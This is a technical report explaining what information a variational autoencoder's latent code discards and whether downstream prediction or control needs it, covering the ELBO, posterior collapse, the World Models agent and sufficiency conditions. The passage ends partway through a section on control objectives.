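# What a Variational Autoencoder Discards, and Whether Later Prediction or Control Needs It

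## The VAE, its code, and three ways a downstream system can lack information

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks trained together to compress data and rebuild it. The encoder turns an observation, such as a camera frame, into a latent code, a short list of numbers. The decoder turns the code back into a frame. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the method as a way to fit probability models to large datasets, and mentioned data representation as one use, along with denoising and visualization.

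Builders of game-playing agents and driving systems have since discarded the frame and had a second system predict or act from the code alone. A 64 × 64 color frame holds 12,288 numbers, while its code may hold 32. But the second system then has only the information the encoder kept, and ordinary VAE training contains no signal about what that system will need.

### The training objective

For each observation $x$, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, $q(z \mid x)$, rather than one fixed code. Usually each number in the code has its own bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The VAE then draws the code as $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise. This formula confines the randomness to $\epsilon$, which has no learned parameters, so gradient descent can adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The decoder defines $p(x \mid z)$, the probability of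 each possible observation given the code. The prior, $p(z)$, is a default distribution over codes that doesn't depend on the observation. Kingma and Welling used independent bell curves with mean 0 and spread 1 for the prior.

Ideally training would raise $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model as a whole gives to real frames. That requires an integral over every possible code, which nobody can compute for a neural decoder of any size. Training therefore raises a stand-in that never exceeds it, the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

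$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards reconstruction. It measures how probable the decoder makes the original frame, given a code drawn from the encoder's distribution. For a Gaussian decoder with a fixed variance, a higher value means a lower squared pixel error between the reconstruction and the original.

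The second term is a penalty on the code, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over samples from the first distribution, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each sample is under the first distribution than under the second. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The ELBO is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$ because the gap between them is also a KL divergence, between the encoder's distribution and the exact distribution over codes that the prior and decoder imply for that frame.

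For a single number in the code, the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. If the encoder outputs $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every frame, the penalty is zero and the number carries no information about the frame. If it outputs $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ for some frame, a value the decoder can easily tell from its neighbors, the penalty is about 3.8 natural-log units, or 5.5 bits. Every distinction the code preserves adds to the penalty, and it raises the ELBO only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than it adds. Neither term depends on a task, so pixels and probabilities determine how a limited code is divided among the contents of a frame.

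### A limit on everything downstream

The mutual information between two variables is the average reduction in uncertainty about one from learning the other. Formally, it is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent. If a traffic light is red half the time and green half the time, a code that always determines the color carries one bit of information about it. A code that gives the wrong color one time in ten carries about 0.53 bits, and a code that is independent of the color carries none.

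Now let $S$ be a fact about the world, $X$ the observation, $Z$ the code, and $Y$ anything that a later system computes from the code alone, whether a forecast, an action or a restored image. The data-processing inequality states that

$$I(S;Y) \le I(S;Z) \le I(S;X)$$

where $I$ stands for mutual information. The reasoning is short. Since $Y$ comes from $Z$ and nothing else about $S$ feeds into it, $Z$ and $Y$ together carry no more about $S$ than $Z$ does, and $Y$ by itself cannot carry more than the pair. The same argument covers the step from $X$ to $Z$. So nothing computed from the code alone can recover what the encoder removed, however large the later network or long its training. A decoder may still paint a convincing traffic light, because the streets in its training data had traffic lights, but the color will be a guess.

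The inequality applies only to systems that have nothing but $Z$. A system that also stores earlier codes or its own past actions can get information from those too. The inequality also doesn't measure how hard information is to extract. Shuffling the pixels of every frame by the same fixed rule removes no information, but a small network that could find the road in the original frames may fail on the shuffled ones.

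### The car and the monsters

This report uses several terms from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. The state is the set of facts about the environment, such as positions and velocities, that determine what happens next and what earns reward. The reward is a number the environment returns at each step to score how the agent is doing. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. A world model is a learned model that predicts how observations or codes change as the agent acts, for use in planning or in training a policy. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) points out that researchers sometimes stretch "world model" to cover any network with predictive structure somewhere inside it.

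In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an early agent of this kind and tried it on two video games. In Car Racing, which shows a track from above, the agent steers, accelerates and brakes. It loses 0.1 points every frame and gains 1000/N points for each of the track's N tiles it visits, so a car that covers every tile in 800 frames scores 920. An average of 900 over 100 random tracks counts as solving the game. In the other game, a scenario from the shooter Doom, the agent has to survive fireballs thrown by monsters across a room.

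The agent had three parts. A VAE compressed each frame to a code of 32 numbers in Car Racing and 64 in Doom. A recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from step to step, predicted the next code from the current code, the action and the hidden state. For the car, the hidden state was 256 numbers. The controller was a linear map that computed each of the three driving commands as a weighted sum of the code and the hidden state, plus a constant. It had 867 parameters, compared with more than four million in the VAE.

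Ha and Schmidhuber trained the parts one after another. They recorded 10,000 runs of random play, fitted the VAE to the frames, fitted the recurrent network to the resulting codes, and only then searched for controller weights that scored well. In Car Racing, the reward played no role until that last stage. Later designs mix the parts more. In Dreamer, a family of agents that Oh describes as an answer to the 2018 system's limits, the encoder receives the recurrent state along with the frame, whereas the 2018 encoder receives only the current frame. The older design is a useful case study because its separation makes clear what information each part had.

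Ha and Schmidhuber reported that their Doom VAE reproduced the detailed brick pattern on the side walls, which does not matter for dodging fireballs, while their Car Racing VAE failed to reproduce the road tiles on which the reward is based. They attributed this weakness to training the VAE separately, since an encoder trained without reference to a task has no way to favor what the task needs. They suggested that training the VAE together with a network that predicts reward might help, but that the encoder would then need retraining for each new task.

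The bricks and the tiles come from two different VAEs, so the bricks did not take up capacity that the tiles needed. A better comparison is within the Doom VAE, which reproduced the bricks but not the correct number of monsters. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the Doom controller entirely inside the recurrent network's simulation of the game, and it still survived an average of 1,092 time steps in the actual game, where 750 counts as success.

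### Removed, hard to read, or never in the frame

For the car, Ha and Schmidhuber also tested what the agent could do without its recurrent state.

| Input to the controller | Controller | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | Linear | 99 | 632 ± 251 |
| Code only | One hidden layer of 40 units | 1,443 | 788 ± 141 |
| Code and recurrent state | Linear | 867 | 906 ± 21 |

With the code alone and a linear controller, the car wobbled and ran off the track on sharp corners. These scores and the missing tiles suggest three ways a downstream system can lack a fact it needs, each with a different remedy. If the encoder removed the fact, the system needs a different encoder. If the code contains the fact in a form the system cannot read, the system needs a stronger reader or a better-arranged code. If the fact was never in the frame, the system needs some kind of memory.

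The road tiles are the example of removal. The evidence is indirect because it comes from the decoder's pictures, and a decoder can fail to draw something that the code contains. But training pushes both networks toward the same reconstruction, so it is more likely that the encoder lost the tiles. It is less clear how much this loss affected the agent. The complete agent solved the game without the tiles, perhaps because the outline of the road already shows where to drive. Even when a reward depends on some detail, a good policy may not need that detail in the code.

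The hidden layer takes in the same 32 numbers as the linear controller, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot add information about the frame. If the 156 extra points reflect a real improvement, they came from information that was already in those numbers but was hard for the linear controller to use. For example, the right amount of braking may depend on the combination of a bend's sharpness and the car's place on the road, but a weighted sum can only add their separate effects.

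Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, offer some support from the same game. They first trained a small network without memory, which receives a VAE code and an action, for reward alongside an earlier policy. They then fitted new linear policies that took only the network's hidden layer as input. Some of these policies averaged 800, and the best came close to the published record. The nonlinear layer between code and controller seems to account for much of this performance, although the action it also receives may have provided some information about the car's motion.

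Motion is the obvious candidate for information that no single frame contains. *Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints* (2021) points out that one frame of this game shows where the car is, but not its direction or velocity. However, the game's full image does include a readout of true speed, in a strip of indicators along the bottom, according to Gymnasium's *Car Racing* page. In *World Models (The Long Version)*, ADGEfficiency (2019) published code for a reimplementation of the agent. This code cuts each 96-row image at row 84 before resizing it, and the result resembles the images in the original paper. If the original code did the same, the VAE never received the speed readout.

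Adding the recurrent state, which supplies a history, raised the score to 906. The size of the controller does not explain this, because the controller that scored 906 had fewer parameters than the one with the hidden layer. Skill at prediction does not explain it either. Tallec and colleagues (2018), in the blog post *World Models*, rebuilt the agent and left the recurrent network at its random starting weights. The agent averaged 870 ± 120, compared with 860 ± 120 with a trained network. They think that even a random recurrent network retains traces of earlier frames, which reveal the car's velocity.

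This is plausible and consistent with the scores, but the scores do not prove it. Successive frames of a race look much alike, so the 256 numbers in the hidden state are also a large set of nonlinear features of something close to the current frame. Part of the gain from the recurrent state could therefore come from making information easier to read, as the hidden layer did. A controller with 256 hidden units and no memory would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Ha and Schmidhuber describe only the two memoryless controllers in the table. Noise is another possible explanation, because the code is a random draw around the encoder's mean, and a system with access to several draws can average some of the noise away.

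The ± figures measure the spread of an agent's results across 100 tracks, not how much its scores would change if it were trained again, so it is unclear how much a difference in scores shows. A recent reproduction by flydexo, in *World Models*, scored 915.9 with the complete design, after a naive implementation scored about 600. The repairs included changes to how the VAE's loss weighted reconstruction against the KL penalty and how the recurrent network sampled its training codes. A flawed version of the full agent can therefore do as badly as the code-only agent in the table.

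Failures are just as hard to interpret. In *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, Risi and Stanley (2019) gave the encoder and the recurrent network random weights, evolved only the controller, and found that the car never learned to drive. When they evolved all three parts for the score, without a reconstruction loss, the car reached 903 ± 72. The encoder clearly matters, since Tallec and colleagues found that a random recurrent network was good enough when a trained VAE supplied its codes. But a random encoder may lose the information about the road or may only scramble it, and a score of zero would not distinguish between the two.

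We can learn more from measuring a particular fact than from measuring a score. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), which describes a driving system that still uses a VAE, compares the errors of a motion-estimating network on road video with and without VAE compression. With compression, the average error in forward speed rose from 0.46 to 0.59 meters per second, or 28 percent, while the error in the position of the lane lines rose by only about 1 percent. These results don't show whether the cues to speed are gone or survive in a form that this network uses poorly.

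## How the training objective decides what the code keeps

The KL penalty limits how much information the code carries, and the reconstruction term determines which information. For linear networks and Gaussian data, a short calculation gives both. Whether the code keeps a fact depends on how many pixels the fact changes and by how much.

### The rate limits the information

Researchers call the KL penalty, averaged over all observations, the rate, $R$. It has two parts. Let $q(z)$ be the aggregate code distribution, which pools the codes of the whole dataset. For any observation and code,

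$$\log\frac{q(z \mid x)}{p(z)} = \log\frac{q(z \mid x)}{q(z)} + \log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

Averaging over observations and their codes turns the left side into the rate. On the right it gives the mutual information between observation and code, plus the KL divergence between the aggregate distribution and the prior:

$$R = I(X;Z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Menon, Blei and Vondrick (2022), in *Forget-me-not! Contrastive Critics for Mitigating Posterior Collapse*, conclude from this identity that maximizing the ELBO directly discourages information in the code. The mismatch with the prior cannot be negative, so the rate is an upper limit on the information. For example, if the encoder outputs $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every frame, the code carries no information, but the rate is still 2 nats (natural-log units), all of it from the mismatch.

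The distortion, $D$, is the average reconstruction loss, $-\log p(x \mid z)$, so the average ELBO is $-(D + R)$. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, use the two quantities to bracket the information:

$$H - D \le I(X;Z) \le R$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the data, the average number of nats needed to describe an observation without a code. Given the code, the description takes $D$ nats, so the code must supply at least $H - D$.

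The ELBO depends only on the sum of the distortion $D$ and the rate $R$, so two models with the same ELBO can carry very different amounts of information in their codes. If the networks were flexible enough, the lowest possible sum would be $H$, and any split of $H$ between rate and distortion would reach it. The possible splits range from a code that holds the whole observation, which the decoder simply reconstructs, to an empty code, where the decoder reproduces the distribution of observations without using the code.

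Alemi and colleagues deliberately produced an empty code. They generated data from a hidden two-valued variable, split about 70 to 30, and added enough noise that each observation carried 0.5 nats of information about it. A flexible VAE trained on the ELBO matched the data distribution almost perfectly, but its rate was only 0.0002 nats. They then trained the same model to minimize distortion while holding the rate near 0.5 nats. It matched the data equally well, reached a rate of 0.4999 nats, and its codes formed two clusters, one for each hidden value. Dozens of random initializations gave essentially the same results.

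With less flexible networks, the ELBO does favor one split, but Alemi and colleagues warn that which one it favors depends sensitively on the architecture. A good ELBO is therefore weak evidence that a code is informative.

### The KL weight and the decoder variance

Many VAEs multiply the KL penalty by a weight, $\beta$, and minimize $D + \beta R$. A larger $\beta$ makes information in the code more expensive. So does a larger decoder variance, $\sigma^2$, which is the amount of pixel noise the decoder assumes around its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. (The encoder's spread, also written $\sigma$, is a separate quantity.) For a Gaussian decoder with a fixed variance,

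$$D + \beta R = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \beta R + \text{constant}$$

Multiplying the objective by $\sigma^2$ does not change where its minimum is, and it leaves half the squared error plus $\beta\sigma^2 R$. The minimum therefore depends on $\beta$ and $\sigma^2$ only through their product. Kim and Lee (2024) make the same point about the gradients in *Beta-Sigma VAE*, and add that a study that reports $\beta$ without $\sigma^2$ cannot be reproduced from its description.

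The choice of $\sigma^2$ is often hidden in the implementation. Kim and Lee note that a decoder trained on plain squared error has an implied variance of ½, which holds when the program sums the error over pixels. If it instead averages the error over 4,096 pixels but still sums the KL penalty, $\beta\sigma^2$ becomes 4,096 times larger. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025), which describes a VAE for musical phrases, gives an example of such a mismatch. Its KL weight is only 0.01, but the codes are still strongly regularized because the reconstruction loss is computed per token and the penalty once per sequence. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) points out that the total penalty also grows roughly in proportion to the number of code dimensions, and scales $\beta$ to compensate when comparing codes of different sizes.

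A VAE can also learn $\sigma^2$. The logarithm of the variance then stays in the loss, the best value for $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error per pixel, and $\beta$ has an effect separate from that of $\sigma^2$. Kim and Lee report that learning the variance tends to give better results, but that the variance can drift toward zero and make training unstable.

### A worked example

Suppose the data are Gaussian and the encoder and decoder are linear. Principal component analysis divides the variation among frames into uncorrelated directions, each a fixed pattern of pixel changes. The variance along each direction, $\lambda$, is an eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. We can then treat each direction separately.

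If the code spends $r$ nats on a direction, the smallest mean squared error it can leave there is $\lambda e^{-2r}$, a standard result for Gaussian data. The direction therefore adds

$$\frac{\lambda e^{-2r}}{2\sigma^2} + \beta r$$

to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives $\lambda e^{-2r} = \beta\sigma^2$. So the code spends information on a direction until the remaining error falls to $\beta\sigma^2$, which takes

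$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\lambda}{\beta\sigma^2}\ \text{bits}$$

If $\lambda$ is at or below $\beta\sigma^2$, encoding any information about the direction adds more to the loss than it removes, so the best $r$ is zero.

A linear VAE can reach this optimum. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) proves that for $\beta = 1$ its best solution matches that of probabilistic principal component analysis. For each kept direction, the squared decoder weight is $\lambda - \sigma^2$ and the variance of the noise in the code is $\sigma^2/\lambda$. Substituting these into the KL formula gives the same number of bits. The pooled codes also match the prior exactly, so none of the rate is wasted. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) extends the analysis to other values of $\beta$ and finds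 that the collapse condition depends on $\beta$ and the decoder variance only through their product.

Suppose a 64 × 64 grayscale frame varies in two ways. Its overall brightness changes, so all 4,096 pixels vary together with a variance of 0.01 each, giving $\lambda = 4{,}096 \times 0.01 = 40.96$. A 2 × 2 marker in a fixed place also changes shade, so its four pixels vary together with a variance of 0.25 each, giving $\lambda = 4 \times 0.25 = 1$. (The two patterns overlap slightly, but this changes the eigenvalues by only about 0.001.) The table shows the allocation for $\beta = 1$.

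| Reconstruction loss | $\beta\sigma^2$ | Brightness shift | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, $\sigma^2 = 1$ | 1 | 2.68 bits | 0 bits |
| Squared error summed over pixels | 0.5 | 3.18 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Gaussian, $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ | 0.01 | 6.00 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Squared error averaged over pixels | 2,048 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The top row fixes $\sigma^2$ at 1, and Lucas and colleagues observe that many public implementations do the same. At this setting the marker disappears from the code because it covers fewer pixels than the brightness shift, even though each of its pixels varies 25 times as much. Doubling either the number of pixels or the variance of each one adds half a bit to a direction that is already in the code.

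Suppose the marker is a warning light and the brightness shift is a passing cloud. A driver needs the light and can ignore the cloud, but no value of $\beta\sigma^2$ keeps the light and drops the cloud. As $\beta\sigma^2$ falls, the code keeps more directions in order of decreasing variance, so it always keeps the cloud before the light. Shortening the code has the same effect, and a linear VAE with room for only one number will encode the cloud. The calculation takes no account of how much a fact matters to the task. In Wang and Ziyin's version of the model, it could do so if the decoder predicts something other than its input, because the threshold then applies to how strongly the input predicts that target. Several training changes described later are based on this.

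### What nonlinear networks change

A nonlinear encoder can store the same fact in fewer bits than a linear one. Suppose the marker now keeps a constant shade, one unit brighter than a dark background, but appears at random in any of 1,024 cells of a grid. A linear VAE needs a separate direction for nearly every cell, each with $\lambda \approx 0.004$, so it drops all of them when $\beta\sigma^2 = 0.01$. A nonlinear encoder can store the position in about 10 bits, or 7 nats. Doing so removes a squared error of about 4 per frame, which lowers the distortion by 200 nats at $\sigma^2 = 0.01$. Storing the position therefore lowers the total loss, and does so for any $\sigma^2$ below about 0.29.

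The reduction in reconstruction error from encoding the marker's position still depends on the marker's area and contrast, and the increase in the KL term depends on how unpredictable that position is. The section on small objects gives examples from trained agents.

*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a criterion for nonlinear networks as well, under which the whole code collapses when $\sigma^2$ exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data. In a test on eight-dimensional Gaussian data whose largest eigenvalue was 1, the rate fell to zero at about $\sigma^2 = 1$, as predicted. Li, Zhang and colleagues also report agreement on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, whose largest eigenvalues after preprocessing were 23.78 and 22.15.

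The moving marker shows that the criterion doesn't always predict the best code. The marker's largest eigenvalue is about 0.004, so the criterion predicts collapse at $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, but storing the position would improve the ELBO by well over 100 nats per frame. Li and colleagues analyze whether the empty code is stable under small changes. It can be stable even when a much better code exists far from it, and whether training finds the better code depends on where training starts.

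With this qualification, the linear theory predicts the direction of the effect fairly well. Lucas and colleagues trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 code numbers on images of handwritten digits, and counted a number as collapsed if its KL penalty was below 0.01 nats for at least 99 percent of inputs. With $\sigma^2$ fixed at 10, about 90 percent of the numbers collapsed and the rate was 29 nats. At $\sigma^2 = 1$, 27 percent collapsed and the rate was 125 nats. At $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, none collapsed and the rate was 696 nats.

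The pattern was less regular for photographs of faces. As $\sigma^2$ fell from 1 to 0.1, the share of collapsed numbers rose from 2.5 to 33 percent, yet the rate more than doubled. The count of unused numbers is therefore a poor measure of the total information in the code.

### The sampled code and the encoder's mean

The bit counts limit the precision of the sampled code, $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, but not of the encoder's mean, $\mu$, which many downstream systems use instead because it has no random noise. In the linear example with $\sigma^2 = 1$, a sample carries 2.68 bits about the brightness shift. The mean is an exact multiple of the shift, so a system that reads $\mu$ can recover the shift to numerical precision. The threshold still decides which directions are present in the mean. The marker's weight in the encoder is zero, so it is missing from both the mean and the sample.

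In practice, networks rarely reach an exact zero. Suppose the encoder's mean changes by 0.001 when a marker appears, while its spread stays at 1. The penalty is less than a millionth of a nat, and a sample carries practically no information about the marker. A network that receives the mean and multiplies it by 1,000 can still detect the marker. The information is present in $\mu$, but in a form that is hard to use, and nothing in the training objective keeps it there. A test of what a VAE has kept should therefore report whether it used samples or means.

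### Why codes collapse

In posterior collapse, some or all of the numbers in the code carry no information about the observation. One cause, shown in the worked example, is a $\beta\sigma^2$ larger than the variance of the direction. In that case collapse is the correct solution to the training problem, so better optimization will not prevent it.

Many researchers attributed collapse to the KL term. Lucas and colleagues showed that in linear VAEs the ELBO adds no local optima beyond those of $\log p(x)$, and concluded that the decoder variance causes collapse and that the model needs to learn it. Wang and Ziyin reply that collapse can occur with or without a learned variance, and attribute it to the part of the KL term that pulls the code's mean toward zero. For a linear VAE with fixed settings, the two accounts give the same threshold for collapse.

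The nonlinear results support Wang and Ziyin's doubt about the remedy. When Lucas and colleagues let the digit VAEs learn $\sigma^2$, 74 percent of the code numbers still collapsed if the variance started at 10, compared with 23 percent if it started at 0.01. But some collapse is harmless, since the best ELBO among these runs came from models in which 48 percent of the numbers had collapsed.

A strong decoder is another reason the code may keep little information. An autoregressive decoder predicts each pixel or word from the ones before it, as a language model does. If it can reproduce the full data distribution without the code, its distortion already equals the entropy $H$. Putting information in the code then adds to the rate and lowers the distortion by no more than the same amount, so a model that uses the code can at best match the total loss of one that ignores it.

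*Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives to Prevent Posterior Collapse* (Melis, György and Blunsom, 2020) describes several reasons why training favors an empty code over an otherwise equally good one that carries information. The encoder's distribution usually fits the true distribution over codes imperfectly, so the ELBO understates the benefit of using the code. Randomly sampling the code also adds noise to the gradients. Both problems disappear when the decoder ignores the code.

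Melis and colleagues also prove that an empty code cannot be optimal when the data has dependent parts that the decoder treats as independent given the code. Most image decoders treat pixels this way, so they have to get the shared structure of an image from the code. This explains why complete collapse is less common for images than for text. The proof assumes that the model is otherwise free to fit the data, so it does not apply when $\sigma^2$ is fixed too high. It also does not guarantee that the code keeps any particular fact. Collapse is a concern again in sequence models, because their decoders may also receive a memory of earlier frames.

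Training can also end with an uninformative code when a better one is available. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, tracked 500 synthetic sequences during the training of a VAE whose code was a single number. Early on, the decoder began to use the code, but the encoder still gave nearly the same mean for every sequence. Because the code carried almost no information about the sequence, the decoder stopped depending on it, and training ended in collapse. When He and colleagues updated the encoder many times for each decoder update, the encoder kept up with the decoder and the code remained informative.

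### Detecting and preventing collapse

The simplest sign that a code carries little information about the input is a rate near zero, either for the whole code or for single numbers in it. A high rate doesn't prove that the code is informative, as the encoder that always outputs $\mu = 2$ shows. Subtracting an estimate of the mismatch between the pooled codes and the prior from the rate gives an estimate of the mutual information between the input and the code. According to He and colleagues, the usual version of this estimate is biased and, in expectation, gives an upper bound on the mutual information.

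Another common measure counts the active units, which are the numbers in the code whose means vary across observations by more than a small threshold. The count describes the means rather than the sampled values, and it depends on the threshold. A more direct test replaces the code with random noise from the prior and checks whether the decoder's output gets worse. None of these measures shows which facts the code carries, so a code can have a high rate and every unit active and still lack the marker.

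Lowering $\beta$ or $\sigma^2$ is the most direct countermeasure. Two other standard ones leave the final settings alone:

- KL annealing starts training with a KL weight of zero and raises it to 1, so that the code becomes useful before the penalty applies. It can help training avoid a bad local optimum. But the final objective is unchanged, so it cannot help if an empty code is the best solution. Lucas and colleagues found that the code typically collapsed again once ordinary training resumed.
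- Free bits removes the penalty on each code number until its KL divergence exceeds a set allowance. This makes a small amount of information free, although the reconstruction term still determines what fills the allowance. Lucas and colleagues cite reports that the method makes training less stable.

Other methods act directly on the amount of information in the code. Alemi and colleagues set a target rate for the total. Menon and colleagues add a network called a critic, which has to match each code to the observation it came from among several candidates. The critic can only do this if the code and the observation share information, so rewarding correct matches raises their mutual information. A newer proposal, *λ-VAE* (2026), uses variance equalization. These methods can keep a code from being empty, but they don't guarantee that it contains information about the task. For example, the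 critic can match codes to frames by the brightness of the sky.

### A current case: codes for user preferences

Collapse also occurs outside image modeling. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then trains a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Variational Preference Learning adds a code for each user to the standard reward model, which treats all users alike. The encoder computes this code from a set of the user's choices, and the decoder predicts the reward from the code, the prompt and the response.

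Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this method on four types of simulated users, who judged responses by helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. The user code had no active units with either of two language models at KL weights of $3 \times 10^{-7}$, $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$. The method predicted about 57 percent of choices correctly, the same as a standard reward model with no user code.

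Two further tests confirmed the collapse. Replacing the code with noise from the prior barely changed the decoder's predictions. On a simpler dataset about pets, Kim and Kim reversed every choice a user had made, and the encoder in a collapsed run gave nearly the same output for both sets of choices. Their method trains the encoder to flip the sign of the mean when the choices are reversed, and it also changes the encoder's distribution and the decoder. It kept most units active and raised accuracy on the four user types to about 62 percent.

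The size of the penalty does not seem to explain this collapse. In a version with two types of users, the original method collapsed at the smallest penalty weight but had about 90 percent of its units active at a weight ten times larger. Kim and Kim suggest that noisy preferences make the encoder hard to train, while the decoder can already predict well from the prompt and response alone. Even an active code may contribute little. In the two-type version, the smaller model had 88 percent of its units active, but its accuracy was 62.4 percent, against 62.3 percent for a standard reward model.

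### Failures that harm later tasks without collapse

Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks*, studied VAE failures other than posterior collapse. They used VAEs with the usual Gaussian encoder, mostly on small synthetic datasets with a known correct answer. To separate the objective's faults from poor optimization, they started half of their training runs at the correct parameters and still found that other solutions had a higher ELBO.

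These solutions harmed four kinds of task. Where the correct distribution over codes was too complex for the encoder, the VAE sometimes distorted the data distribution, which harmed the generation of realistic samples and the detection of unusual inputs. In other cases the VAE fitted the data well but rearranged the code, so that its numbers no longer matched the underlying factors. When Yacoby and colleagues supplied labels for part of the data, the VAE could ignore them and generate nearly identical samples for different groups. Such a VAE is useless for estimating how a patient would look under another label. Finally, VAEs wrongly estimated how much of the data was noise, which harmed compression and defenses against adversarial inputs.

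Misjudging the noise variance $\sigma^2$ changes what a code keeps. In one test, the correct value was 0.01. Training with that value and then choosing the variance that maximized the ELBO gave 0.014, while learning the variance together with the networks gave 0.020. In the linear model, doubling $\sigma^2$ removes half a bit from each well-represented direction and drops any direction whose variance lies between the old threshold and the new one. Yacoby and colleagues advise setting the variance from domain knowledge or choosing it with an unbiased estimate of the likelihood.

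The study shows that a good ELBO does not guarantee a useful code. None of its tasks involved control or predicting what happens next, so it does not measure how often a poor code harms control. The rearranged codes are also a different problem from lost information, since a flexible enough model might still recover the original factors from them.

### How small the penalty is in current image tokenizers

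Many recent image generators run a diffusion model on the codes of an autoencoder called a tokenizer. The diffusion model generates new codes by removing noise step by step. These tokenizers are usually still called VAEs, but their KL penalty is very weak. *Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder* (2025) gives a typical weight as, for example, $10^{-6}$, and explains that large weights often make the model collapse.

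The noise in the trained code is better evidence than the nominal KL weight, which can mislead. *SpeeDiff* (2026) reports the average logarithm of the code's variance for a range of KL weights. These averages correspond to typical spreads of about 0.001 at a weight of $10^{-6}$, 0.03 at $10^{-5}$ and 0.34 at $10^{-4}$. A fully collapsed number in the code would have a spread of 1. At a weight of $10^{-6}$, a sample is almost identical to the encoder's mean, so the tokenizer is close to an ordinary autoencoder with no noise.

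There are reasons to keep a small penalty. In *SpeeDiff*, generation was best with a penalty weight of $10^{-5}$ and consistently worse with no penalty. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that a nearly noiseless code leaves the decoder sensitive to the small errors a diffusion model makes, and adds a separate loss to increase the code's variance. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) added a penalty of weight $10^{-6}$ to an autoencoder trained for reconstruction. Every quality measure improved except pixel error on unfamiliar data, though this was a single training run.

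Raising the KL weight can also make content harder to recover from the code. *REGLUE Your Latents with Global and Local Semantics for Entangled Diffusion* (2025) compresses the features of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without pixel reconstruction. A linear classifier trained on the compressed features was most accurate at identifying what was in the image when there was no KL penalty, and its accuracy fell steadily as the KL weight rose.

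In a tokenizer of this kind, the KL penalty is therefore unlikely to be why a fact is missing from the code. Kim and Kim's user codes collapsed at even smaller KL weights, but their decoder could work without the code, which an image decoder cannot do when the code is its only input. A few numbers in the code could still have collapsed without noticeably changing the average spread. More likely causes are the size of the code, the capacity of the networks, and a reconstruction loss, perhaps with perceptual terms, that gives little weight to a small marker.

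## What prediction and control require of a code

A missing marker does harm only if a later prediction or decision depends on it. Information theory gives an exact condition for a code to keep enough information for prediction. There are several conditions for decisions, because a code can keep enough information to express the best behavior and still mislead an agent that hasn't learned that behavior yet.

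### Predicting a target

Let $X$ be the observation, $Z$ the code and $Y$ the target. The code is sufficient for $Y$ if

$$I(Y;X \mid Z) = 0$$

The left side is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much information about the target the frame adds, on average, once the code is known. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) gives the equivalent condition $I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X)$, which means that a sufficient code carries as much information about the target as the data-processing inequality allows. If the frame shows a traffic light clearly, the earlier code that gets its color wrong one time in ten falls 0.47 bits short of this maximum, so it is not sufficient for the color. It may still be sufficient for the position of the lane lines.

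A shortfall puts a floor under the prediction error. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, study a policy that receives the state $S$ and a code $Z$ of its goal $G$. They measure its error as the average KL divergence between the optimal distribution over actions and the policy's own, and prove that

$$\text{error} = \text{modeling error} + I(A;G \mid S,Z)$$

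where $A$ is the optimal action. More data or a larger network can reduce the modeling error, but not the second term.

A code can be sufficient for one target and useless for a closely related one. In an example from Hyeon and colleagues, an agent on a number line moves one step left or right toward a goal. The value of the agent's position, meaning the total reward it can expect if it acts optimally, depends only on the distance to the goal. A code that stores this distance is therefore enough to predict the value exactly. But the code is the same whether the goal is one step to the left or one step to the right, so the agent can't use it to tell which way to go.

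### Choosing actions and learning to choose them

*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) defines sufficiency for control in terms of aliasing and Q-values. An encoder aliases two states if it gives both the same distribution over codes. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total reward, usually with later rewards discounted, that the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts optimally afterwards.

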